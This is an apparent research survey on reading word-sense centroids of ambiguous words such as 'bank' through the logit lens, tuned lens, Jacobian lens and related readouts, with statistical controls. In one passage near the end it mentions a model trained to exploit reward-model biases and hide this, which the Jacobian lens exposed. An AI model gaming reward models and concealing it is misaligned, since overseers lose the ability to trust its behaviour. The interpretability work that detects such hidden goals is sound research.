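The shared part b may also explain some of the guesses in nostalgebraist's post, which used the same model. nostalgebraist mentions "enormous" and "massive" as sensible guesses after "GPT-3, an", but Jorgensen and colleagues found both words near the top for stories of every genre. The post's example of early-layer nonsense is "Garland", which is also among the top 15 tokens for the uncentred fantasy and sci-fi averages at layer 1. Only a few words overlap, but this suggests that a plain logit lens partly shows what the model's activations have in common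 regardless of the text.

Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average of general web text, whereas a sense offset subtracts the word mean. Their centred vector therefore still contains general differences between stories and web pages. At layer 1, its lowest-scoring tokens for fantasy include "Advertisement", "News" and "Reply", which have more to do with web pages than with fantasy. Subtracting a word mean removes such differences if the sentences for both senses come from the same kind of text. The averages also include activations at words like "magical" in the stories, so the lists may partly repeat the input. Readers must judge the lists by eye, without a score or a control vector.

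*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports similar lists for emotions. It describes a study of Claude in which Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors for twelve emotions and put them through the unembedding matrix. The top five tokens for "guilty" were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". The replication, on Gemma, also found mostly related words, such as "proudly" and "beaming" for "proud", but its lists were noisier. Its list for "guilty" included "irée", the ending of "soirée", and a rare Korean syllable. A difference between averages can therefore decode to related words in more than one model. However, genres and emotions run through whole stories, and the sense of one noun may produce a much weaker signal.

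### What a readable list can contain

A list of words for the financial sense of "bank" can look sensible for three different reasons. It can repeat the word itself ("bank", "Bank", "banks"), contain likely next tokens ("account", "robbery"), or contain words related to the sense ("money", "loan"). These are easy to confuse, but most people mean only the third when they say that a vector can be read as a meaning.

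*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) shows these kinds of content side by side. It introduces a type of model with 16 learned vectors for each token. To make a prediction, the model adds up the vectors for all the tokens so far, weighted by context, and multiplies the sum by the output matrix. The tokens that score highest for a vector are therefore exactly the ones it promotes in a prediction. In an ordinary transformer, an activation from layer 6 still has to pass through the later layers, so the tokens that score highest for it may not be the ones it promotes.

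One of the 16 vectors mostly encodes relatedness, and for "tasty" its top tokens are "tasty", "culinary", "tasted", "delicious" and "taste". Another encodes what comes next, and for "pizza" its top tokens include "cutter", "tracker" and "makers". Hewitt and colleagues call these sense vectors, but say that they don't correspond to word senses as usually understood. For "interest", the top tokens of the next-token vector include both "rate" and "groups", which go with different senses of the word.

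Research on function vectors has found a similar mixture. Adding a function vector to a model's activations makes the model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that for most tasks the decoded tokens are possible answers. In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026), vectors given extra training more often decoded to the name of the relation, such as "plural" for the task of turning singular nouns into plural ones.

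No published study seems to have decoded the sense centroids of ambiguous words at every layer and compared the lists with controls. Scott and colleagues applied the logit lens to single activations at the ambiguous word. The closest thing to a readout of senses as words is in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, which decodes sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. For each of two uses of a word, the researchers took the feature with the strongest response and multiplied its direction by W_U. The top seven tokens for two of the words were:

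| Word and sense | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| "space", the universe | flight, plane, shuttle, gravity, craft, Engineers, planes |
| "space", a gap | Layout, occupied, spaces, vacated, space, shuttle, occupancy |
| "ball", a dance | oons, istics, oon, antine, park, asso, asted |
| "ball", for games | handler, player, ball, wright, hand, players, disposal |

The paper takes such lists as a sign that the features correspond to word meanings. The lists for "space" do differ in line with its senses. But five of the seven tokens for outer space are natural continuations of the word, as in "spaceflight", "spaceplane", "space shuttle", "spacecraft" and "spaceplanes". The list for the dance sense of "ball" has nothing to do with dancing. "Balloons", "ballistics" and "ballasted" all begin with "ball". The paper connects "park" with social gatherings, but it more likely completes "ballpark".

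These lists are still evidence about the senses of "space", because a model that predicts "craft" after one use and not after another must distinguish the two. However, they are more like predictions than descriptions of meaning. The researchers show only three words, and they acknowledge that the strongest feature doesn't always match the meaning. A feature also differs from a centroid, because it is a direction that the autoencoder learned from many words, and the researchers picked it from a single sentence.

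Comparing the list with the model's next-token predictions can help separate related words from likely continuations. If "account" ranks high in the offset at layer 6 and also gets a higher probability at the last layer after financial uses of "bank", it may be on the list because it often comes next. Words that rarely follow "bank", such as "wealth" for the financial sense and "mud" for the river sense, are more informative about meaning.

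### Shared matrices and early layers

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so decoding the vector at "bank" before layer 1 mostly means taking the dot product of the row for " bank" with every row of that matrix, including itself. The resulting list will tend to contain "bank" and tokens with similar rows, such as "Bank" and "banks". No layer has processed the vector yet, so the list shows only which rows resemble each other, even if it looks meaningful.

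The embedding of "bank" is the same in every sentence, so it cancels in the sense offsets. The information that attention copies from "river" to "bank" is still a problem. If some of the original direction of "river" survives the copying, the shared matrix will decode it as "river". The word would then appear in the offset's list because it was in the sentence, which doesn't show that the offset represents the sense.

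The centred genre vectors may be an example of this. At layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, the fantasy vector already decodes to "Elven", "warrior" and "jewel", and the sci-fi vector to "cosmic", "interstellar" and "asteroid". Little contextual processing can have happened by then, and GPT-2 XL also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the simplest explanation is that the average contains the embeddings of words common in those stories.

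If a model has separate input and output matrices, a token's embedding won't necessarily decode to that token. The model's early layers may well be unreadable through the unembedding matrix even where they contain the same information as GPT-2's. Comparing its early layers with GPT-2's can therefore mislead readers about which layer first distinguishes the word's sense in each model.

### Testing whether a list is legible

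People are good at finding meaning in lists of words, so a few fitting tokens aren't enough to show that a centroid captures a sense. Suppose 500 of the 50,257 tokens would strike a reader as financial. A random list of 20 tokens then has an 18% chance of including at least one. Two senses and 12 layers give 24 lists, and if they were random and independent, the chance that at least one contains a financial token would be about 99%.

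To avoid this, a researcher might choose twenty financial words and twenty river words before decoding anything, then record each word's rank in every offset. In a random ordering, the typical rank would be about 25,000. A simple score is the average logit of the financial words minus that of the river words, which should be positive for the financial offset. This score also uses information from words that never rank near the top.

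Several controls show how large such a score can be without a real difference in sense:

- *Shuffled labels.* Shuffle the sense labels, recompute the offset, and decode again. After a thousand shuffles, the real score should exceed nearly all the others. This tests for sampling noise but not for topic or templates, because shuffling mixes those as well.
- *Random vectors.* Decode random vectors of the same length as the offset, with the same fixed scale. Tokens with long rows in W_U tend to get extreme logits from any vector, so some tokens will appear in many of the lists. Random vectors are an easy control to beat, since real activations vary mostly in certain directions. The offset of another ambiguous word, such as "pitcher", is a stricter one.
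- *Held-out words.* Leave out of the score every word that occurs in the sentences, along with its other forms. If "river" is in half of the river sentences, its rank shows little. "Shore" or "mud" would be better evidence if neither occurs in any of them.

A language model can judge the lists when there are too many for people. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) decodes the difference between a model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject. A grader model, GPT-5-mini, then counts how many of the top 20 tokens are relevant. The grader received a description of the subject and the most frequent tokens in the training data, so it could easily find a connection. For senses, it would probably be better to hide the label, mix in lists from shuffled centroids, and ask the grader which sense of "bank" each list fits, with "neither"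 as an option.

A list of top tokens can pass every test and still omit much of what is in the offset. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* tried to rebuild each function vector from its 100 highest-scoring tokens, but the rebuilt vectors usually did not work as well as the originals. *AlgoTrace* (2025) repeated the test with vectors for reasoning steps and also found that they usually contain more than their top tokens convey.

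### Which layers read as vocabulary

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide the best general evidence that middle layers can be read as words, in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of Chinese sentences from Wikipedia and used the logit lens at every layer to compare the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither was more probable than chance. After layer 17, the English token was clearly more probable than the Chinese one until layer 31, when the model was about to produce Chinese. The input contained no English text, so the model can't have copied the English words from it.

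The result was much the same for computer code. After a comma in a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", the middle layers of Llama 2 gave "and" a higher probability than the number that came next. The controls, "or" and "not", scored lower than "and". The test covered 6,923 commas.

Both experiments concern what comes next, so they show that the middle layers express predictions in a vocabulary people can read, but not that the meaning of the current word is readable there. Layer 6, where Ma and colleagues found the senses of English homonyms to be farthest apart in the Llama 3 models, is also probably too early for the plain logit lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers for a similar reason.

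The lens produced mostly symbols with no clear meaning from the middle layers of BLOOM, a model trained on a more even mixture of languages. Yet those layers represented a sentence and its translation as more similar than two unrelated sentences, so their activations were organised by meaning even though the lens could not turn them into words.

### How a clear split can decode to nothing

The senses of "bank" may form two perfectly separate groups in a PCA plot and still give an offset with no recognisable words, because the directions of greatest variance need not align with the rows of W_U.

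*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured the angle between the main directions of variance among activations for different prompts and, for each prompt, the row of W_U for the token the model was about to predict. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged 83.8 degrees for short questions, 86.7 for story openings and 85.8 for a mixed set that included code and several languages. At the last layer, it fell to about 73, 82 and 81 degrees. Most of the variance shown in a PCA plot therefore has little direct effect on the logit of the predicted token.

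Guda argues that models keep other variation away from the prediction so that it doesn't interfere. That may be true, but the directions would also be nearly perpendicular by chance. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is usually within two degrees of perpendicular to any given axis, and it makes an angle of about 87 or 88 degrees with the space spanned by ten axes. The measured averages are at or slightly below those values, so the alignment is weak, but no weaker than expected by chance. The prompts also differed in much more than the sense of one word. The finding supports only the general point that variance is a poor guide to what can be read through W_U.

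The same geometry shows how "money" could be missing from the top ten. Suppose the financial offset in GPT-2 Small has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the row for "money", an angle of about 87 degrees. If the other rows have the same length and point in random directions, their cosine similarities with the offset will have a standard deviation of about 0.036 (one divided by the square root of 768). Around 8% of them will exceed 0.05 by chance, so "money" will rank about 4,000th. Unrelated tokens will fill the top of the list, with similarities of up to about 0.15.

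That offset could still separate every financial sentence from every river sentence. Its connection with money would also be easy to detect by averaging its similarity to financial words chosen in advance. If twenty such words each had a similarity of 0.05 and their rows were otherwise independent, the average would be about six standard errors above zero. Rows for related words aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the average can still reveal a signal that no top-ten list would show.

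In other cases, no choice of words would help. The separation may reflect something that single tokens don't express, such as the position of "bank" in the sentence. GPT-2's normalisation also completely removes the direction that adds the same amount to all 768 coordinates.

A direction may also matter only to later layers. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that a direction in a middle layer already has the meaning it would have at the output. But an MLP at layer 9 can respond to the sense of "bank" along any direction it has learned to use, even one that doesn't resemble the unembedding row for "money". The full title of *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes such a case, in which function vectors "operate beyond the logit lens" by changing what a model does even though the lens doesn't decode them.

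## Readouts corrected for changes between layers

If the offset between two senses of "bank" decodes to unrelated tokens, the layer may represent the sense along a direction that later layers must convert before the unembedding matrix, W_U, can map it to related tokens. Several lenses replace this conversion with a matrix applied to the activation before W_U.

For example, suppose a model has two numbers per activation, and the rows of W_U for "money" and "river" are (0, 1) and (0, −1). After an early layer, the financial centroid is (2, 0) and the river centroid is (−2, 0). The centroids are far apart, but both words have a logit of 0 at both centroids (ignoring normalisation). Suppose the later layers add 1.5 times the first number to the second. The final activations are then (2, 3) and (−2, −3), so "money" has a logit of 3 in the financial case and −3 in the river case. Multiplying the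 early centroids by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1.5, 1) gives the same final activations, so applying W_U after this multiplication distinguishes the senses at the early layer.

In a real model, the later layers are nonlinear and their effect depends on the context, so no single matrix can replace them exactly. The lenses differ in how they choose the matrix, which affects the words they produce.

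### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, train a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer l:

TunedLens_l(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l · h + b_l))

The constant vector accounts for what the remaining layers add on average, which may be far from zero and which the plain logit lens leaves out. The matrix accounts for changes in the directions along which activations vary. These directions drift from layer to layer, and in many models they change sharply at the last one.

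Training leaves the model itself unchanged. For each token of a text, Belrose and colleagues compare the lens's probabilities q with the model's final probabilities p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = sum over tokens t of p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

The divergence is 0 when p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. Training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimize the average divergence. It runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total.

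The gains are largest in models where the plain lens fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the plain lens did not, even in a version that keeps the model's own last layer. The plain lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities diverged from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues report a divergence of 0.0068 bits between the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

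In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the plain lens often ranked the input token first, so its list for "bank" would tend to start with "bank" in either sense. In BLOOM-560M, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the plain lens, whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer.

For a sense offset, the constant b_l cancels:

(A_l · μ_s + b_l) − (A_l · m + b_l) = A_l · d_s

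A researcher should therefore apply only A_l to an offset, because adding b_l would put the same irrelevant tokens into every list. The plain lens's constant error also cancels in an offset, so the tuned lens's only remaining advantage there is that it corrects for directions that change between layers.

### Does the tuned lens read the layer or predict the output?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to predict the final output, whatever the layer itself represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer on prompts where the model must work out an unstated intermediate step. The paper ranks the tuned lens below even the plain lens for studying such steps.

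The objection is especially serious for word senses, since the sense of "bank" hardly affects the next token. Suppose the model gives "account" a probability of 2% after financial uses and 0.1% after river uses, and predicts everything else the same way in both. A lens that gives "account" 1% every time misses the difference between the senses completely, but if both senses are equally common, its average divergence from the model's predictions is only about 0.008 bits. Training therefore barely penalizes the lens for mistranslating the sense at "bank", although the lens may learn the translation from other words where the same direction affects the prediction more.

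Belrose and colleagues partly address the concern that a lens might find information the model doesn't use. They train their lens to match the model's own output rather than outside labels, so training doesn't reward it for finding such information. They also found that the directions that most influence the lens tend to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output. A linear map also can't do much computation of its own. If it turns the financial offset into "loan", the activation must contain something that predicts "loan", but this may be a correlate of the sense, such as the topic of the text.

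Each layer has its own matrix, so a list may change from layer 6 to layer 7 because the matrices differ rather than because the activations do. Belrose and colleagues found that a matrix trained for one layer usually works at nearby layers with only a modest loss. One can therefore decode both offsets with the layer 6 matrix and see whether the lists still differ.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026 to find out what an activation makes the model likely to say, now or later. The method, described in *Verbalizable Representations*, uses derivatives and needs no training.

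Take the activation h_l,t after layer l at position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The last-layer activation at position t′, which is either t or a later position, then changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) · δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian matrix. In GPT-2 Small it is 768 by 768, and the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final activation changes with the j-th number of h_l,t. When t′ equals t, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the effect of δ on what the later layers add. When t′ is later than t, δ can affect the final activation at t′ only through attention.

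The Jacobian for one prompt reflects what that prompt happens to do with the activation. The researchers wanted the general tendency, so they averaged over all starting positions, all later positions and 1,000 prompts resembling training text:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, t, and t′ ≥ t

The readout then has the usual form:

JLens_l(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h))

If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the plain logit lens.

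The lens can be applied to a sense centroid without any change, because multiplying an average by a matrix gives the average of the products:

J_l · μ_s = J_l · (h_1 + … + h_n)/n = (J_l · h_1 + … + J_l · h_n)/n

As with the plain lens, the centroid's logits can differ from the average of its members' logits only because of normalisation. Since J_l is linear, J_l · d_s equals J_l · μ_s − J_l · m. The fixed scale for the offset's logits should come from J_l · m.

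The J-lens arguably suits offsets better than whole activations, because a Jacobian measures the effect of a small change and an offset is a change, though not necessarily a small one. The J-lens also averages over later positions, which may help because the next token is often the same for both senses, while words such as "loan" or "mud" could follow a few tokens later.

### What the Jacobian lens finds at different depths

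*Verbalizable Representations* mostly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gives each layer's depth as a percentage. Up to about 38% depth, the lists are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From there to about 92%, they contain concepts that often are neither in the text nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead.

In the Llama 3 models, the separation between homonym senses that Ma and colleagues measured peaks about 20% of the way through the layers. If the J-lens behaves in these models as it does in Claude, it would be noisy where the senses are farthest apart. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the lens fails at these depths or the early activations contain nothing that the model could put into words. A clear separation between sense centroids would show that the activations contain some information about the sense,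 but not that the model can verbalise it.

The Anthropic paper has no example with a homonym. The example that comes closest to describing a word's meaning is a list that begins with "shark". At the comma after that word, the lens gives "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A good readout for a sense of "bank" would look roughly like this. However, the list could easily continue with "whale" or "fish", so part of the readout may again be prediction.

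The paper does test artificial ambiguity. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They tested 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and varied the proportions of the mixture. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed names. In early layers, its position changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was usually close to one end of the line, and the J-lens still ranked at least one of the countries highly when the evidence for both was equal.

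The word "bank" is ambiguous in a different way. It has a single ordinary embedding, and the context decides between the financial and river senses, whereas here the embedding was abnormal and the context favoured neither country. The same measurement would be easy to apply to "bank", since it only involves projecting single activations onto the line between two centroids. With sentences that fit both senses, it could show whether the model settles on one.

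### One token per concept, and a small share of the variance

The J-lens has one direction for each vocabulary token, so it can't directly express a concept that takes several tokens, such as "credit union". The different senses of an ambiguous token also share one direction. *J-Space* (2026), an article that explains the method and tries it on an open model, mentions this as a weakness. If "branch" appears in a list for "bank", it could mean a local office or part of a tree by the water, and only the other words in the list can show which.

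Long lists can also consist mostly of near-duplicates, such as "bank", "banks" and "banking". To avoid this, the Anthropic researchers sometimes look for a few J-lens directions whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, comes as close as possible to the activation. Once the sum includes "bank", adding "banks" improves the match very little, so a different word is more likely to be chosen.

These sums account for only a small part of an activation. With about 25 active directions, the typical number, they explain at most 10% more of the variance than random directions do. The paper also tests vectors built much like sense offsets. To represent an unstated concept such as China, it averages the activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracts the average over all such concepts. Sums of 25 J-lens directions typically explained 10–15% of the variance in these vectors. If sense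 offsets are similar, even a sensible list of 25 words would leave out more than four-fifths of the difference between the senses.

### Replications in open models

The J-lens was first tested on Claude models, which outsiders can't inspect. *JLence*, a personal code repository, reimplements it for two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Gemma-2. One of its prompts asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, and the repository lists the rank of "Paris" at each layer:

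| Model | J-lens | Plain lens in the middle layers | Plain lens unreliable until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 at layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | about layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 at layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | top by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 | layer 31 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" ranked first by layer 6 of 28, so useful readouts may begin earlier in small models than in Claude. However, the table covers only one prompt. According to the repository, its averages often use small text samples, which makes the earlier readable layers noisy.

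*J-Space* reports a similar result for Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the plain lens gave "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens gave "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. This result also comes from one prompt, chosen by someone who knew which word to look for.

*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens matched it 10.7% of the time and the plain lens 2.7%. In the 1.5B model, the plain lens did as well as the J-lens or better through the middle layers.

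In GPT-2, the J-lens seems to work less well than the plain lens. An informal replication on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium found that the plain lens ranked the model's next token higher at nearly every layer. That alone is weak evidence, because the J-lens isn't designed to predict the next token, but the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead. The tester averaged over at most 150 text samples instead of 1,000. Leaving out the first positions of each text, where GPT-2 has massive activations, improved the J-lens a great deal, but it still did worse than the plain lens.

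The two sets of results are compatible. The J-lens corrects for changes in direction between layers, but the plain lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so there may be little to correct. The J-lens also averages over many contexts, which adds error. For a study of "bank" in GPT-2 Small, it makes sense to start with the plain lens and use the J-lens as a check.

### The same activation with a differently fitted lens

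The tuned lens and the J-lens are both fitted on a collection of text, and the choice of text can change the words they produce. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares J-lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text by applying them to the same activations from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64–100% of the prompts, depending on the layer. Refitting a lens on other text in the same language changed the top token for only 1–10%.

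In one example from Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese prompt asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26, the English lens gives "London" and the Chinese lens gives the Chinese word for London. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts at one layer. These disagreements undermine the argument that a model "thinks in English" because a lens gives English words in its middle layers.

He and colleagues varied only the language, but a lens fitted on financial news could plausibly give different words for the river centroid than one fitted on novels. When decoding sense centroids, it is safer to fit the lens on two different collections of text and distrust words that appear with only one.

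### Splitting a score into features

He and colleagues propose comparing lenses by the features that produce a token's score. Their Sparse Readout Prism (SRP) trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W_U instead of on activations. It approximates the row w_v for each token v as

w_v ≈ w̄ + z_v,1 · g_1 + z_v,2 · g_2 + …

where w̄ is the average row, the g's are feature directions shared by all tokens, and most of the weights z are zero. Since a logit is a dot product, the score splits in the same way:

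logit of v = w̄ · x + z_v,1 · (g_1 · x) + z_v,2 · (g_2 · x) + … + remainder

Here x is the vector that the lens passes to W_U. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the plain lens in Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features account for 20.43 of this difference and the remainder for −0.06. Features for software defects contribute the most. The row of W_U for "bug" is the same in every sentence, but in a sentence about insects, other features contribute more to its score.

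For the London prompt, the same feature contributes most to the top token in both lenses. More generally, when the English and Chinese lenses for Ministral gave different top tokens, the same feature still contributed most to both in 60–61% of cases, so different top tokens often express the same concept.

He and colleagues also tested word senses on CoarseWSD-20. From the training sentences, they chose the eight features whose contributions to the ambiguous word's own score best distinguished each sense from the others. They then assigned each test sentence to the sense whose features made the largest total contribution. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each sense, so a method can't do well just by favouring the common sense:

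| | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Eight features, shuffled labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Nearest centroid, all of x | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

This is the closest any of these methods has come to a test on sense centroids, which are the benchmark in the last row. The centroids still classify best, but eight features achieve most of their accuracy, and one can look up which tokens each feature belongs to. The test with shuffled labels shows that the result isn't due to chance, but not that readout features are better than other directions. Senses differ slightly along many directions, so the eight best of several hundred random ones might also do well.

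SRP could make a weak offset easier to read. A feature combines what the rows of related tokens have in common, so it can pick up a signal too small to bring any one of those tokens into the top ten, much like averaging over financial words chosen in advance. But the dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B has 65,536 features, so some will match any offset by chance, and the shuffled-label controls are still necessary. Features also vary between training runs. When He and colleagues trained several dictionaries in the same way, a new one recovered 72–75% of the tokens that two others agreed on.

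### The concept lens

The methods so far are meant to reproduce the overall effect of the later layers. The concept lens from David Bau's group at Northeastern University uses only a few attention heads, chosen because they copy whole words.

In *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) illustrates how heads are selected with the text "I hear the cardinals! I hear the". The model splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", so it must produce "card" first to repeat the word. Feucht takes one attention head's output at the last position and inserts it at the same position in a prompt without the word. If "card" becomes more likely as the next token, the head copies tokens. If "inals" becomes more likely one token later, after "card", the head probably copies the whole word. A few heads strongly raise the probability of the later token, and Feucht calls them concept heads.

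When a head attends entirely to one position, it multiplies the vector there by two learned matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream. The concept lens does the same for all the selected heads at once:

concept logits = W_U · (sum over concept heads of W_O · W_V) · h

The lens needs no further training, because it uses matrices already in the model. For "cardinals", h is the activation at "inals", where the model has processed the whole word. The lens treats every selected head as if it attended to this position, whether or not it does in the actual text.

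Some evidence suggests that these heads carry meaning rather than spelling. Feucht copied the outputs of 80 of them from a prompt translating "boat" from Japanese to Chinese into one translating "cloud" from Spanish to Italian. The model then often produced "barca", the Italian for "boat". Across such tests, it gave the copied concept almost 40% of the time, close to its accuracy in translating from Japanese to Chinese.

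Feucht, Wallace and Bau, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the concept lens on analogies in Llama-2-7b. They took the activation for each country and capital after "She travelled to", and checked whether Beijing was the country or capital closest to Athens − Greece + China. Untransformed activations gave the right answer about 50% of the time at best. With the concept lens, accuracy was comparable to the model's when it was prompted to complete the analogies. A token lens, which uses the token-copying heads instead, raised accuracy on analogies such as code − coding + dancing = dance from about 30% to 80%.

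These results suggest that the two sets of heads can partly separate what a word means from how it is written. This would be useful for "bank", whose senses look similar mainly because they share a token. But the analogies compare transformed vectors with each other and don't test whether the lens gives sensible lists of words, for homonyms or for any other words. "Cardinals" would be a good homonym to test, since it can mean birds or churchmen.

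Feucht found that the concept lens's matrix lacks the expected low-rank structure, which would keep a small "semantic subspace" and remove everything else. Keeping only the matrix's strongest directions didn't improve accuracy, and the results stayed about the same with more than 256 directions.

### Names of several tokens

None of these readouts can give "Eiffel Tower" as a single entry. The Entity Lens, from *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025), has the model generate the whole name instead. It feeds the activation at the name's last token back into the model as if it were an input embedding, followed by a learned vector that works like an instruction to write out the name. Morand and colleagues train a separate vector for each layer and leave the model unchanged.

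The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly from middle-layer activations. They did so for only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the activation doesn't simply store the preceding tokens. When the model was also given the original text, it reproduced 93% of names.

The lens can produce associations when applied to words that aren't names. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it gives "Paris" for "City of Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark". But the activation goes through all the model's layers again, so the association may form during decoding rather than already be in the activation.

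The lens is poorly suited to distinguishing the two senses of "bank" because it is trained to repeat the words that the activation came from, so the ideal output for both senses is "bank". If it were retrained to produce fuller names, it would be more useful for senses that are names, such as Amazon the company and Amazon the river. The lens also gives only one answer, without the ranked alternatives that make weak signals visible.

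### What each lens would give for a sense centroid

The last column of this table is a prediction based on how each method works, because none of the studies above decoded a homonym's sense centroids.

| Lens | What researchers fit | Main assumption | Likely result for a sense of "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit lens | Nothing | Earlier layers use the same directions as the last one | Good in late layers, mostly next tokens |
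| Tuned lens | A matrix and a constant per layer | Predicting the final output reveals what the layer represents | Next tokens at earlier layers, with little trace of the sense |
| Jacobian lens | An average of derivatives per layer | The average effect in other texts applies to "bank" | Related or later words in middle layers, noise in early ones |
| Concept lens | A choice of attention heads | The chosen heads read this layer and carry meaning | Related words with less of the token itself |
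| SRP | A dictionary for the rows of W_U | Related tokens share features | Groups of related tokens, using another lens's output |
| Entity Lens | An instruction vector per layer | The model can read its own activation as an input | "bank" for both senses |

For the first four, averaging the activations before or after multiplying by the matrix gives the same result. The order matters for the Entity Lens because the model processes the centroid through all its non-linear layers. Feeding in an average that occurs in no sentence could produce a name that fits none of the sentences.

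### What would show that a readout is correct

Correcting a lens makes the list of words it produces harder to judge, because a sensible word may come from the activation or from the correction. Researchers have no independent record of what an activation means, so they rely on indirect tests.

Agreement with the model's final prediction is the easiest criterion to measure but the least relevant to inspecting word senses. A lens can score well by predicting "and" after every "bank", regardless of the word's sense, and can score badly because it reveals an intermediate concept that never reaches the output.

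Another approach is to test the readout on a task with known steps. *Verbalizable Representations* gives Claude Opus 4.5 the problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens readout, 21 reaches the top first, 42 follows about eight layers later (on the percentage scale), and 49 comes last. This is better evidence than a plausible list of words, because the researchers knew the order in advance and none of the three numbers is in the prompt. The labels for the "bank" sentences give the intended sense of each one, but not the words a correct readout should contain or the layer where they should appear.

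A readout is also more credible when different lenses agree on it, especially if they rest on different assumptions. A word that appears in both the J-lens and concept lens readouts is unlikely to be an artefact of one lens's matrix. However, both lenses use W_U, so they share its single row for "bank" and any tendency it has to favour certain tokens.

Researchers can also test whether a lens finds something that was deliberately trained into a model. The Anthropic researchers used a model that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this. At the start of the model's answers to ordinary questions, the J-lens's top 25 tokens included "reward" and "bias". Neither word was in the J-lens's top 25 for a model without this training, and the plain lens did not find either word in the trained model.

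A similar test for word senses could use invented words, as Arora and colleagues did. One would train a small model on text in which a new word replaces half the occurrences of "banana" and half the occurrences of "door". The new word would have exactly two senses, and W_U would still have a row for "banana" and a row for "door". A correct readout of the new word's "banana" centroid should rank "banana" and "fruit" above "door" and "hinge", and the reverse for its "door" centroid. If a lens failed this test at a layer where the two centroids clearly separate, its failure to find "money" in the financial centroid of "bank" at that depth would be very weak evidence about what that centroid encodes.

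## Swapping and changing senses to test the readouts

Even a lens that passed this test would show only that an activation contains information about the sense, not that the model uses it. Wu and colleagues note that such information may be a by-product of training with no effect on behaviour, and cite earlier work that argues for testing this by intervention. For "bank", that means changing the activation and checking whether the model continues the text differently.

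### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. A researcher could do this for "bank" in three steps:

1. Run the model on "The local bank holds my money" and save the activation at "bank" after layer 6.
2. Run the model on "The steep bank holds the water", but after layer 6 overwrite the activation at "bank" with the saved one.
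3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the probabilities of the next token.

If the predictions move towards those for the financial sentence, something in the saved activation caused the change, but not necessarily the word's sense. The swap replaces all 768 numbers, including whatever they encode about the previous word, the grammar of the sentence and the most likely next token.

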